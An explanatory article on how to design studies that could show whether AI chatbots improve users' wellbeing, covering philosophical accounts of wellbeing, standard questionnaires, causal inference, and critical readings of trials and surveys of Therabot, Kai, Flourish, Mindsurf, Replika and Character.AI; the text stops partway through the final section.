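# Study designs that could show an AI system improves its users' wellbeing

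## What it means for an AI system to improve a user's wellbeing

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers and economists have long argued about it, and researchers now also measure it in experiments on artificial intelligence, because many people bring their private lives to chatbots built on large language models. Surveys and usage data suggest that up to 20% of users regularly ask such systems for personal advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*). Companies also sell apps whose chatbots offer support for anxiety or low mood. To find out whether any of this helps, researchers run randomised trials, which assign people to conditions by chance so that the groups differ only by luck before the study starts.

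An AI system improves a user's wellbeing when it causes the user's life to go better. Showing this requires both an account of what makes a life go better and evidence that the system caused the change. A study can fail by measuring something that does not matter to the person, or by attributing to the system a change that would have happened anyway.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows that division.

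Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, only the duration and intensity of each experience count. For a hedonist, an AI system improves its users' wellbeing if it leads them to spend more of their lives feeling good and less feeling bad. The good feeling counts the same whether it comes from a solved problem or a flattering falsehood, provided the falsehood does not hurt later.

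Many people resist the hedonist view that wellbeing consists only of pleasant experience, and Robert Nozick's experience machine explains why. The machine gives people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, and they never notice that it isn't real. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in for life, because people want to do things and not only feel as if they were doing them. The thought experiment applies fairly directly to a chatbot that plays a devoted friend. Hedonists can reply that people who pursue pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so hedonism itself explains why we value activities for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as unresolved and warns against dismissing hedonism because of this one thought experiment.

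Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists favored this idea because choices reveal preferences, whereas pleasure is private and hard to compare between people. On the simplest version of the theory, an AI system improves users' wellbeing whenever it gives them what they currently want.

The simplest desire theory of wellbeing has trouble with bad desires. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, with a free and unlimited supply to meet it. Taking it up would satisfy an extra strong desire every day, but hardly anyone would call that an improvement. Some theorists therefore give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole. Others count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. On that view, whether a chatbot benefits its users depends on whether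 they would still want it if they knew what a year of the habit would do to them. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) illustrates a problem with counting only informed desires, using an example from James Griffin. A better-informed Griffin might love caviar, but the actual Griffin has no taste for it, so serving it to him now wouldn't benefit him.

Objective list theorists hold that things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people in their own right, and some add autonomy. On this view, an AI system improves its users' wellbeing if it helps them understand more, have closer friendships or run their own lives better, even if it doesn't make them more cheerful. Critics find it elitist to call something good for a person who neither enjoys it nor wants it. Hybrid theorists accept part of this objection and hold that the items on the list benefit people only when they also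 bring pleasure or satisfy a desire.

Suppose a man talks to a companion chatbot for an hour every evening and gives it five stars. A hedonist would ask about his mood over the whole week. A simple desire theorist would note that he wanted the conversation and got it. An objective list theorist would ask whether he still sees his friends and whether what the chatbot tells him is true. The three theories often agree in practice, because almost everyone wants friendship and knowledge, as Heathwood points out, and people in pain usually want it to stop. So researchers can run a useful trial without deciding which theory is right, as long as they measure more than one thing and take notice if the measures move in opposite directions.

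### Why a satisfied user may be no better off

Star ratings, renewed subscriptions and hours of use are evidence of preference satisfaction, meaning that users get what they want or choose, whether or not their lives go better for it. The simple desire account of wellbeing is the only one that implies they are therefore better off.

Even on a desire theory of wellbeing, a high rating from a user does not by itself show that the system made them better off. In standard forms of the theory, a desire is fulfilled if the desired thing happens, and feeling satisfied is neither required nor sufficient. A woman who asks a chatbot to help her sleep, enjoys the conversation and rates it highly, but then lies awake until four, has not got what she wanted. Fulfilling one desire can also frustrate others. Heathwood defends the simple form of the theory with the example of a man who craves cherry pie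 and does not know that he has become allergic to cherries. He argues that eating the pie is good for the man in itself but bad for him overall, because it frustrates so many later desires, such as not to be sick and to go on a hike. Judging whether an hour with a chatbot was good for someone overall likewise requires considering its effects on their other desires, and a high rating covers only one desire at one moment.

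The gap is wider on the other accounts. Parfit's drug would have high user retention. Heathwood also mentions the psychologist Kent Berridge, who argues that people can want something without liking it, particularly in addiction. Heathwood then asks whether a gadget benefits people who want it only because advertising manipulated them. A company that tunes a chatbot for heavy use might create some of the desire that the chatbot then satisfies. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and some trials have measured both what users want and how well they are doing.

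User satisfaction is still worth recording as evidence, but it cannot stand in for wellbeing. Peter Railton argued that whatever is good for a person must connect with something they would find compelling, at least if they were rational and aware. If a chatbot raised its users' wellbeing scores while they all disliked it, that would be a reason to check the scores carefully.

### The questionnaires

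Most trials measure wellbeing by self-report, and a few questionnaires recur. The one closest to wellbeing in the ordinary sense is the World Health Organization's five-item index, the WHO-5, which WHO (2024) republished as an open-access text. Respondents read five statements, such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits", and mark how often each was true over the last two weeks, from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). The sum runs from 0 to 25, and researchers usually multiply it by four to get a score out of 100.

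The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) covers symptoms of depression. One item covers trouble falling or staying asleep, or sleeping too much. The number in each version's name is its number of items, so the PHQ-8 has eight, each scored from 0 to 3. The GAD-7 covers seven symptoms of anxiety, scored the same way. Both have two-item short forms, the PHQ-2 and GAD-2, with total scores from 0 to 6. The UCLA Loneliness Scale comes in several lengths, and its scores are comparable only between studies that used the same length.

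| Questionnaire | What it covers | Range | Better score | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | Good mood, calm, energy, rest, interest | 0–100 | Higher | Below 50: poor wellbeing |
| PHQ-8 | Symptoms of depression | 0–24 | Lower | 10 or more: at least moderate |
| GAD-7 | Symptoms of anxiety | 0–21 | Lower | 10 or more: at least moderate |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, three items | Loneliness | 0–12 | Lower | None given here |

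These scales overlap but aren't interchangeable. Kliem, Lohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric evaluation and updated community norms of the WHO-5 well-being index*, gave several of them to a representative sample of 2,515 people in Germany. WHO-5 scores correlated at −0.64 with the PHQ-2 and at −0.54 with the three-item loneliness scale (−1 would mean that one score exactly determined the other). An AI system could therefore improve users' mood without reducing their loneliness.

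This set of items best fits a hedonist view of wellbeing, since nearly all of them concern how people feel. Loneliness bears on friendship, which most objective-list theories include. No item covers whether users have learned anything true or are living the life they want. Self-report also has limits that matter in trials of a conversational product.

### Better off than what?

An AI system's effect on a user's wellbeing is the difference between her wellbeing on some date if she has the system and her wellbeing on the same date if she does not. Statisticians write these two values as Y(1) and Y(0), and the effect as Y(1) − Y(0). Researchers can observe only one of the two values, because she either had the system or did not. Comparing her scores from before and after she got the system does not solve this, because her score might have changed without it.

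Y(0), a user's wellbeing without the AI system, has no definite value until researchers specify what the user would do instead. If a user would score 60 out of 100 after a month with a chatbot, 55 after a month with nothing in its place, 60 after keeping a journal and 66 after talking to a friend, then the chatbot's effect is +5, 0 or −6. Each figure is correct for its alternative, and a comparison with a search engine would give a fourth. If the question is how AI affects people who already have friends to talk to, a comparison with nothing is the wrong one, however well researchers carry it out.

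People who design medical trials call the fully specified question the estimand. *Estimands in published protocols of randomised trials* lists its five parts: the population, the conditions to compare, the outcome measure, the summary statistic for the comparison (for example, a difference in averages), and how to handle later events such as people stopping early.

Whether an AI system improves wellbeing depends on what it is compared with, as a trial by Luettgau and colleagues shows. They had 2,302 people in the UK talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model in wide use at the time. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked to the same model about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the first group said they had followed the advice, yet the groups did not differ significantly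 in wellbeing (the gap was −0.02 on a combined score, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04). Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, it can't show whether either conversation was better than none. The result therefore doesn't establish that AI advice does nothing for people, although the paper's title rather suggests that reading.

Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, compared access to an AI app with ordinary life. They recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress and gave a random half of them free access to Mindsurf, a commercial app. Its AI agent draws on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to rethink unhelpful thoughts and take up activities that lift their mood. The other half, a waiting-list control group, got nothing from the researchers until they received access after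 six months. About 15% of the control women had seen a therapist in the past month, and access to the app raised the share seeing a therapist by about 5 percentage points. The effect of access therefore includes some extra therapy, although the researchers conclude that therapy does not explain most of the gain.

Random assignment can estimate the average of Y(1) − Y(0) across a group, though not its value for any one person. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 2,000 volunteers, and those who get heads receive the chatbot. Before the trial begins, the two groups will have much the same mix of ages, moods, troubles and good intentions, as well as traits no one measured, because only chance decided who went into which group. The average score of the group without the chatbot therefore estimates what the chatbot group would have averaged without it. Subtracting that score from the chatbot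 group's average gives an estimate of the average effect. This average can hide differences between people. An average gain of 5 points could mean that everybody gained 5, or that half gained 15 and the other half lost 5.

### A worked example: 5.5 points on the WHO-5

One month into the trial by Angelucci and colleagues, women in the control group averaged 33.8 out of 100 on the WHO-5, and women with access to the app scored 5.5 points higher. That difference is about 1.4 points on the questionnaire's original 25-point scale, or a little more than one step up on one of its five statements.

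To compare this with results on other scales, researchers convert it to standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) is a measure of how widely people's scores spread around their average, and the conversion is a division:

effect in SD units = difference between the group averages ÷ SD of the scores

Angelucci and colleagues report the 5.5-point WHO-5 gain as 0.32 SD, which implies an SD of roughly 17 points. In the same month, PHQ-8 scores were 1.7 points lower with the app, which they report as 0.31 SD, so the two effects are about the same size in SD terms. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.32 SD puts the average woman with the app above about 63% of the control group, compared with 50% if the app had no effect.

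The size of an effect in SD units depends on which group's SD is used. In the German survey by Kliem and colleagues, the SD was 5.74 on the 25-point scale, or about 23 out of 100. Dividing the same 5.5 points by 23 gives a smaller effect of 0.24 SD. The Mexican women probably had more similar scores because the researchers had admitted only people in distress. An effect in SD units can therefore look larger in a trial with a narrow sample, even if participants improve by the same number of points.

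The 5.5-point improvement looks real but partial. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a study of hospital employees, uses 10 points as the threshold for a clinically relevant change. That threshold applies to one person's change, so an average of 5.5 may include many women who passed it and many whose scores did not change. Women with the app still averaged about 39, well below the cut-off of 50 for poor wellbeing and the German average of 68.

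The 5.5 points come from an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the AI system. In this trial, 87% of the women with access downloaded the app. Excluding the other 13% would make the two groups differ by more than chance, because the control group also includes women who would have ignored the app, and researchers can't identify them to exclude them too.

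The drawback is that the analysis measures the effect of being offered the app, not of using it. If access did nothing for the women who never downloaded the app, a rough estimate of the effect on those who did is 5.5 ÷ 0.87, or 6.3 points. The two figures are close because 87% of the women downloaded it. If only a fifth had, the second figure would be five times the first, and a reader would need to know which one the researchers were reporting.

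*A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* found that some analyses labelled intention-to-treat left out randomised patients, such as those who never took a dose or had no follow-up measurement. Missing answers are hard to avoid altogether. In the Mexican trial, for example, the one-month WHO-5 figures cover 1,850 of the 1,964 women.

### Rival explanations

When users of an AI system report higher wellbeing, the system may be the cause. To establish this, a study has to rule out seven other explanations, or at least show they are unlikely.

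- Recovery that would have happened anyway. People often look for help at a low point and feel better later regardless. The control women in the trial by Angelucci and colleagues averaged 33.8 on the WHO-5 at one month and 38.2 at six, without the app, though part of that rise may reflect who was still answering.
- Self-selection. People who choose to use an AI system, or to act on its advice, differ from those who do not. Participants who followed the chatbot's advice in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues improved more than those who did not, but this was just as true in the hobby group, so a readiness to change may explain both.
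- Attention. Setting aside time, answering questions about one's feelings and getting a friendly reply may help whatever the reply contains.
- The placebo effect, a change in how people fare that comes from expecting help and not from the specific content of what they got.
- The demand effect. Participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, while their lives go on as before.
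- Selective dropout. If the people whom a chatbot fails leave before the final survey, those who remain will make it look good.
- Chance. A fair coin sometimes puts more of the people who were about to feel better into one group, and in a small trial this can produce a large difference.

Random assignment addresses recovery and self-selection because people who are already recovering and people eager to change are equally likely to end up in either group. It doesn't remove attention, placebo or demand effects when one group knows it has a new AI system and the other knows it doesn't. Those effects depend on what the comparison group gets and what everyone believes about it. Selective dropout can also make the groups differ again after assignment. Chance still affects the result, but less as the number of participants grows. With nearly 2,000 women, the 95% interval around the 5.5 points runs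 from about 4.2 to 6.8. Researchers who do not randomise have to address recovery and self-selection in other ways, and usually most of the other problems too.

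## Studies without random assignment

When users decide for themselves whether to use an AI system, researchers need another way to estimate how they would have fared without it. User ratings and reviews don't provide that estimate, so they are poor evidence that an app helped or harmed anyone, though they can suggest how it might. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a paper in the Journal of Consumer Research, starts with reviews of companion apps and finds correlational evidence that the apps ease loneliness, before moving on to other kinds of study. Reviews also come only from people who cared enough about an app to write about it. Someone who deleted it after two days probably left no review, and someone whose chatbot has slowly replaced her friends may have left a glowing one.

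### Before-and-after scores

Before-and-after scores at least measure wellbeing, but their main weakness is regression to the mean. People who start with unusually low scores will, on average, score closer to normal the next time, whatever happens in between. A very low score usually reflects both lasting unhappiness and something temporary, such as a quarrel or a bad week, and the temporary part tends to pass.

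If scores have the same average and spread on both occasions, and we measure them in SDs from that average, the size of the effect is easy to work out:

expected later score = correlation between the two scores × first score

Suppose people start using a chatbot when their wellbeing is 1.5 SD worse than usual, and scores correlate at 0.6 over time. Their expected later score is 0.6 × −1.5 = −0.9 SD, an apparent gain of 0.6 SD without any treatment. That is nearly twice the 0.32 SD that Angelucci and colleagues found when they compared their app with a control group. On the WHO-5, using the German average of 68 and SD of 23, their scores would rise from about 34 to about 47.

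The apparent gain depends heavily on how stable the scores are. It would be 0.3 SD with a correlation of 0.8 and 0.9 SD with a correlation of 0.4. A company that surveys new subscribers when they sign up and again a month later will therefore usually find an improvement, even if its product has no effect. Researchers can't simply subtract this gain, because they rarely know the right correlation for people at the moment they download an app, so they need a comparison group that started equally low.

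Changes in who answers can also bias a before-and-after comparison downward. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters and other personas, twice, about a year apart. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" fell from 4.99 to 4.41 on a seven-point scale. But only 439 of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey answered the second, and those with lower wellbeing at the start were more likely to return, so some of the fall reflects the change in who answered.

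### Surveys at one point in time

A single survey compares users with one another. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. Six questions covered life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. Of the participants, 237 also donated their chats, 4,664 sessions in total.

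People often don't describe their own use very accurately in surveys, and the donated chats helped with this problem. Only 11.8% of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using the platform. Yet 51.0% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and 92.9% of those who donated chats had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship.

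Companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing however the researchers measured that use. The regression coefficient was −0.48 (95% interval −0.70 to −0.25) for people who named companionship as their main purpose, and −0.27 for the share of companionship sessions in the donated chats. But more intense use of any kind was associated with higher wellbeing in the survey data (0.27), though not in the model based on chats.

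Neither headline would be justified, because lonely people may be more likely to seek out companion chatbots. Participants with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose. When the model included the number of these confidants but left out intensity of use, the companionship coefficient was −0.22, with an interval that barely excluded zero. Adjusting for something the researchers did not measure, such as a history of depression, might change the coefficient again.

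This kind of self-selection can hide a benefit. If, without the chatbot, companionship users would score 0.5 SD below other users, and the chatbot raises their wellbeing by 0.2 SD, a survey will find them 0.3 SD below and the chatbot will appear to have harmed them. Zhang and colleagues accept that confounding or reverse causation could explain their result, and call for longitudinal studies and experiments. The title of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* suggests causation more strongly than Zhang and colleagues do.

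Self-selection also affects some results from randomised trials. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots and to different types of conversation for four weeks, and detected no significant effects of these assignments. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, which covers this trial and a companion study by OpenAI, emphasises that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier. Participants chose how much time to spend, so that comparison is as open to self-selection as an ordinary survey.

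### Panels

A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can compare each person with herself. Suppose Ana spends 10 hours a week with a chatbot and rates her loneliness at 6 out of 10, while Ben spends one hour and rates his at 3. The difference between them might have nothing to do with chatbots. A within-person analysis subtracts each person's own average, so Ana's usual 10 hours and Ben's usual one hour both become zero. Researchers can then test whether Ana feels lonelier than usual after a period of 14 hours a week. Anything that stays constant about her, such as her temperament or childhood, drops out of the comparison. Researchers need at least three waves of surveys to use this method to tell whether changes in use come before changes in loneliness.

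The Character.AI panel had two surveys, a year apart. The paper's subtitle states that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing, but intensity of use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later, once Zhang and colleagues had accounted for initial wellbeing and later use (coefficient −0.03, p = 0.51). Initial use was instead associated with lower wellbeing indirectly, through use at follow-up, which participants reported in the same survey as their wellbeing. Someone who had a bad year for other reasons might by then be using the chatbot more and feeling worse. The researchers propose that chatbots displace time with other people, but they measured that time only at follow-up. The indirect associations between initial use and later wellbeing are also very small, at −0.02 to −0.03.

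Zhang and colleagues tried to address the timing problem with a simulation. They invented a mid-year level of use for each person by mixing the first and last reports in different proportions, then repeated the analysis. The association with wellbeing stayed negative, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the first report. This doesn't settle much, because a mixture of two known values contains no new information about the months between them. We would expect the weakening if low wellbeing were driving later use, but also if chatbots did harm that showed up quickly. The researchers acknowledge that the simulation cannot replace more frequent surveys.

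*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed participants in four waves over 12 months. The sample was 2,149 adults from the UK, the US, Canada and Australia, of whom 979 completed every survey, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). In each wave, 26% to 30% of participants reported using chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

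People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. The second finding depends on a single question about isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

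Another possible explanation is that something else in people's lives changed, so Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moving house, breaking up or becoming a parent. Social connection tended to be lower after a break-up, but people who had been through one did not go on to use chatbots more, which counts against break-ups as the hidden cause. Slower changes, such as a friendship fading or a depression coming on, are harder to detect with a list of events. The researchers describe their analyses as exploratory and caution against strong conclusions.

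A panel with several waves doesn't always rule out reverse causation. Imagine a woman who becomes lonelier in March and starts talking to a chatbot most evenings. In the April survey she gives the same answer about isolation as last time, because the question is crude and she hasn't fully admitted the change to herself. In August she reports being lonelier. The data then show her chatbot use rising before her loneliness, although the loneliness came first. Adjusting for her April answer doesn't help, because that answer was wrong. Folk and Dunn also asked about both chatbot use and isolation over the previous four months, so their data can't show which changed first within that period.

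It may therefore matter that the apparent harm showed up on the single question and not on the broader measure, although the single question may also detect real changes faster. Similar problems with timing could produce a false benefit. For example, people who are starting to recover from depression might find the energy to download an app and then continue to recover.

### Matched comparisons

Another approach is to compare users with non-users who looked similar beforehand. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues did this with Reddit posts in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025). They identified users of the companion app Replika by phrases such as "my Replika", and treated each person's first post or comment in a Replika forum as the starting date. They collected posts from the year before and the year after that date.

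For comparison they used three groups: people who posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who posted in forums about films or cute animals. From each person's earlier activity and language, the researchers estimated the probability that he or she belonged to the Replika group, and compared people with similar probabilities. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,849 and 6,770 people in two of the comparison groups, with 5,657 in the voice-assistant group. The final step was a difference-in-differences analysis:

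estimated effect = change among Replika users − change among comparison users

Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes any constant gap between the groups. It gives the right answer only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Replika.

Language that the researchers' classifiers linked to loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts rose more among Replika users than in any of the three comparison groups. Signs of anxiety rose more among Replika users than among users of general chatbots, but not significantly more than among users of voice assistants. The emotional tone of Replika users' grief-related language shifted relative to both technology groups, but not significantly relative to the film and animal fans.

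Life events are the main explanation the study did not measure. A bereavement, for example, could lead someone both to join a Replika forum and to write about loneliness for months afterwards. Yuan and colleagues matched people on earlier signs of distress and checked that the groups had been following similar trends, but they concede that concurrent life events could still account for the results. The choice of posts could also bias the measure. The researchers collected people's entire Reddit histories, in which posts in Replika forums could only come after the starting date. If people talk about loneliness more in those forums than elsewhere, the measure will rise even if nobody feels lonelier.

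Yuan and colleagues argue that randomising people to AI companions would be "neither practical nor ethical". This claim seems too strong, at least for adults who volunteer and can stop at any time. Angelucci and colleagues randomised access to their app among women in distress, and Fang and colleagues randomised how people talked to a chatbot.

### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, something unrelated to users' state of mind determines who has an AI system and when. The Reddit study doesn't qualify, because Replika users chose when to join. Staggered releases, service outages and regional bans might qualify if they meet fairly demanding conditions.

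Staggered release looks the most promising of the three. Suppose a company introduces a memory feature in some countries in March and in others in June. Researchers could compare how wellbeing changed in the two groups during the gap. To support a claim of benefit, they would need:

- wellbeing scores from both groups before March, showing similar trends, from surveys that also reach people who have stopped using the app
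- a reason for the order of release that has nothing to do with how users were doing
- no price cut, advertising campaign or other relevant change at the same time
- evidence that the release changed what people actually used.

If the release raised use of the memory feature by 20 percentage points and average wellbeing by 0.02 SD, the effect on the people who took up the feature would be about 0.02 ÷ 0.2 = 0.1 SD, assuming the release affected wellbeing only through use. Detecting a difference of 0.02 SD would take tens of thousands of survey responses. The effect of the memory feature would also be only weak evidence of whether the chatbot as a whole was worth having.

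Outages are useful to study because a server failure usually has nothing to do with any particular user's mood. But they tend to be short, so researchers would need to be asking people how they felt on the day, and many users would switch to a rival system. A drop in mood could mean that the AI system had been helping or just that the outage annoyed people. Deactivation experiments, which pay randomly chosen users to stop using the system, can last long enough for the annoyance to wear off.

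A ban could last long enough to affect how satisfied people are with their lives. But places with bans differ from places without them, and a ban may coincide with alarming news coverage or other new rules. If researchers compare one country with a ban to one without, they could mistake the effect of any other event in either country for an effect of the ban, even if a million people answered the survey. They would want several regions with bans starting on different dates, plus data on how many people evaded the bans.

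Researchers could study Replika's abrupt removal of erotic role play as a natural experiment. Yuan and colleagues mention that it caused widespread distress among users. The company chose the timing, which addresses one source of bias, but the change reached every user at once, so there is no unaffected group on the same app for comparison. People who quit smoking are also often miserable for a while, so distress at losing a companion is weak evidence that having one made life better.

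A company that plans to release a feature in stages could avoid much of this by drawing lots to decide the order in which users get it. The users still waiting would then form a randomised control group.

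## Trials against a waiting list or no access

A trial against a waiting list accounts for recovery and self-selection by randomly assigning people to get the AI system or wait. If the people with access end up better off, that is good evidence that access helped people like those who enrolled. A university or health service deciding whether to pay for an app may not need to know much more.

The design doesn't show why access helped, because participants know whether they have the app, and some of those who wait are disappointed. The trial therefore measures a sum:

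difference between groups = effect of the app's content + effect of attention + placebo effect + demand effect + harm done by waiting

If the app group scores 6 points higher on the WHO-5 than the control group, the app's content might account for 5 of those points or only 1. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the total difference, but it would not show how much of that difference the content caused.

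### How waiting can inflate an effect

Someone who has been promised help in three months may put off calling a therapist, or feel let down because she wasn't given the app immediately. If so, she does worse than if she had been offered nothing, and the app looks better than it is. Psychotherapy researchers have long worried about this. A trial can also make the app look worse than it is, since a volunteer who wanted a chatbot and didn't get one can open a free one the same evening.

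*Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a scoping review, includes two results that suggest how much a waiting list may inflate an effect. In a pilot trial, a chatbot group improved on depression by 0.98 SD more than a waiting list. In another trial, users of the chatbot Woebot improved by 0.44 SD more than people who got a self-help e-book. The second effect is less than half the first, but the trials had different participants, and the e-book may have helped its readers, which would also reduce the difference between the groups.

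To measure the harm done by waiting, researchers would need a third group that fills in the same surveys but never hears about an app. The difference between that group and the waiting list would be the amount by which waiting inflates the app's apparent benefit. None of the four trials below had such a group.

### Therabot and the 51% fall

Therabot is a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built on generative AI and trained on examples of good psychotherapy. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested it in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, in the journal NEJM AI. They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 participants to get Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts to use it, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Everyone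 answered questionnaires at four and eight weeks.

The figures that most people quote are before-and-after changes in the treated group alone, so they include any recovery that would have happened without a chatbot. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives average falls of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety symptoms and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. An earlier release, Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), gives the trial's size as 106 people, which leaves out the waiting list.

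Over eight weeks, depression scores fell by about 7.9 points among participants with depression who had Therabot, and by about 4.2 points among those on the waiting list. Only the difference of 3.7 points, less than half of the fall in the treated group, is evidence that Therabot helped. That is still a large difference, more than twice what Angelucci and colleagues found with a similar questionnaire. Some of it may come from the daily messages asking participants how they were, a form of attention that the waiting list did not get.

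### Kai and a third group in therapy

A trial can compare an AI system with both a waiting list and another treatment. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2026) did this with 995 distressed university students in Israel. For 12 weeks, 336 students had access to Kai, a chatbot that works through ordinary messaging apps, and 328 waited. The remaining 331 were offered a weekly 90-minute therapy group led by a psychologist.

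Students with Kai finished 9.2 points above the waiting list on the WHO-5 (95% interval 6.1 to 12.2) and 5.7 points above the therapy group. The gap with the waiting list is between 0.4 and 0.55 SD, based on the SDs from the Mexican trial and the German survey. Students with Kai also scored 2.0 points lower on depression than the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between any of the groups.

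The anxiety results are odder, because 12 weeks of group therapy apparently helped no more than being on the waiting list. Kai users scored 2.15 points lower on the GAD-7 than the waiting list and 2.17 points lower than the therapy group. Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, confirms that the therapy group and the waiting list did not differ significantly.

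This can be read in Kai's favour. The therapy group had up to 18 hours of a psychologist's attention and some reason to expect help, yet their anxiety scores were no better than those of students who got nothing. If attention and expectation alone could lower the scores by 2 points, we would expect some sign of it in that group. But students who volunteered for a study of an AI companion may have been disappointed to be assigned to a weekly group. Shoshani suggests, in HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, that a weekly group may not have been enough for some students during a long period of national stress. Whatever the reason, the group therapy did not work for anxiety, so doing better than it is a fairly easy test.

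HCPLive also reports that, among students who started with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9% of the Kai group dropped below the cut-off, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. The gap of 48 percentage points between Kai and the waiting list is hard to reconcile with an average difference of about 2 points, unless many students started just above the cut-off or the most anxious students improved far more than the others. The average is the safer figure to use, because counting people who fall below a cut-off can make a modest average change look like a cure.

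The benefits seemed to last. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports a 10.1-point gap in WHO-5 scores between the Kai and waiting-list groups three months after the programme ended, though Dolan notes that a significant number of participants had stopped responding by then.

Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. The trial's registration also leaves some room for doubt. The paper gives 1 April 2025 as the start of the trial, but the registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), dates from 12 May and gives 10 May as the first day of enrolment. The entry lists six primary outcomes, one of which, substance use, is missing from the list in the paper's abstract. It also specifies blinding only for the outcome assessor,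 which does little to prevent bias when students report their own symptoms and know which group they are in.

### Flourish and the scores that did not move

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as writing down three good things or complimenting someone. They randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions to use the app for six weeks or to join a waiting list with the usual campus support. Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third author advises the company and holds shares in it. The three authors who ran recruitment and data collection reported no conflicts of interest.

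The main coefficients, 0.03 to 0.05 in standardised units, measure how much faster one group changed than the other from survey to survey, so they can't be read as ordinary effect sizes. On the scale for positive feelings, the groups diverged by 0.22 points every two weeks, or 0.66 points (about 0.2 SD) over six weeks. In a direct comparison at week six, the app group scored 0.33 SD higher. The effect on positive feelings was therefore small, but larger than 0.04 SD.

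Flourish users also did better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a broad scale of flourishing. These results all have p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, so none is strong evidence on its own. Negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably.

A demand effect could explain the changes in calm and belonging. The researchers had told the app group that Flourish was a "free, science-based well-being app", and a student who took the hint would be most likely to give more positive answers about those two feelings. The mixed pattern could still count against a demand effect, since students who wanted to please the researchers might have reported less anxiety too.

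Cachia and colleagues concede that without an active control they can't rule out perceived support or demand effects as explanations. They point to students' written answers, in which 58% of participants described an improvement in their overall wellbeing. These answers don't help much, because polite students who had just earned course credit would write the same thing even if they hadn't improved.

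### Six months with an app in Mexico

Angelucci and colleagues ran a bigger and longer trial than the other three, and they declare no financial ties to the company. Their trial is also the only one of the four with a serious attempt to test for demand effects.

The researchers advertised on Facebook and Instagram. About 826,000 people saw the advertisements, 31,000 clicked, and 6,690 completed the first screening. To be eligible, women had to be distressed, aged 18 to 50, without graduate education, and in a household earning less than roughly 1,435 US dollars a month. Those who joined also signed a pledge to take part. The results therefore apply to women who respond to an advertisement about emotional wellbeing and complete the sign-up process. This group reasonably represents an app's likely customers, but not distressed women in general.

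The Mindsurf app combines its AI agent with a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments. The registered main outcome was an index of four questionnaires on depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing. The table shows the difference between women with and without access.

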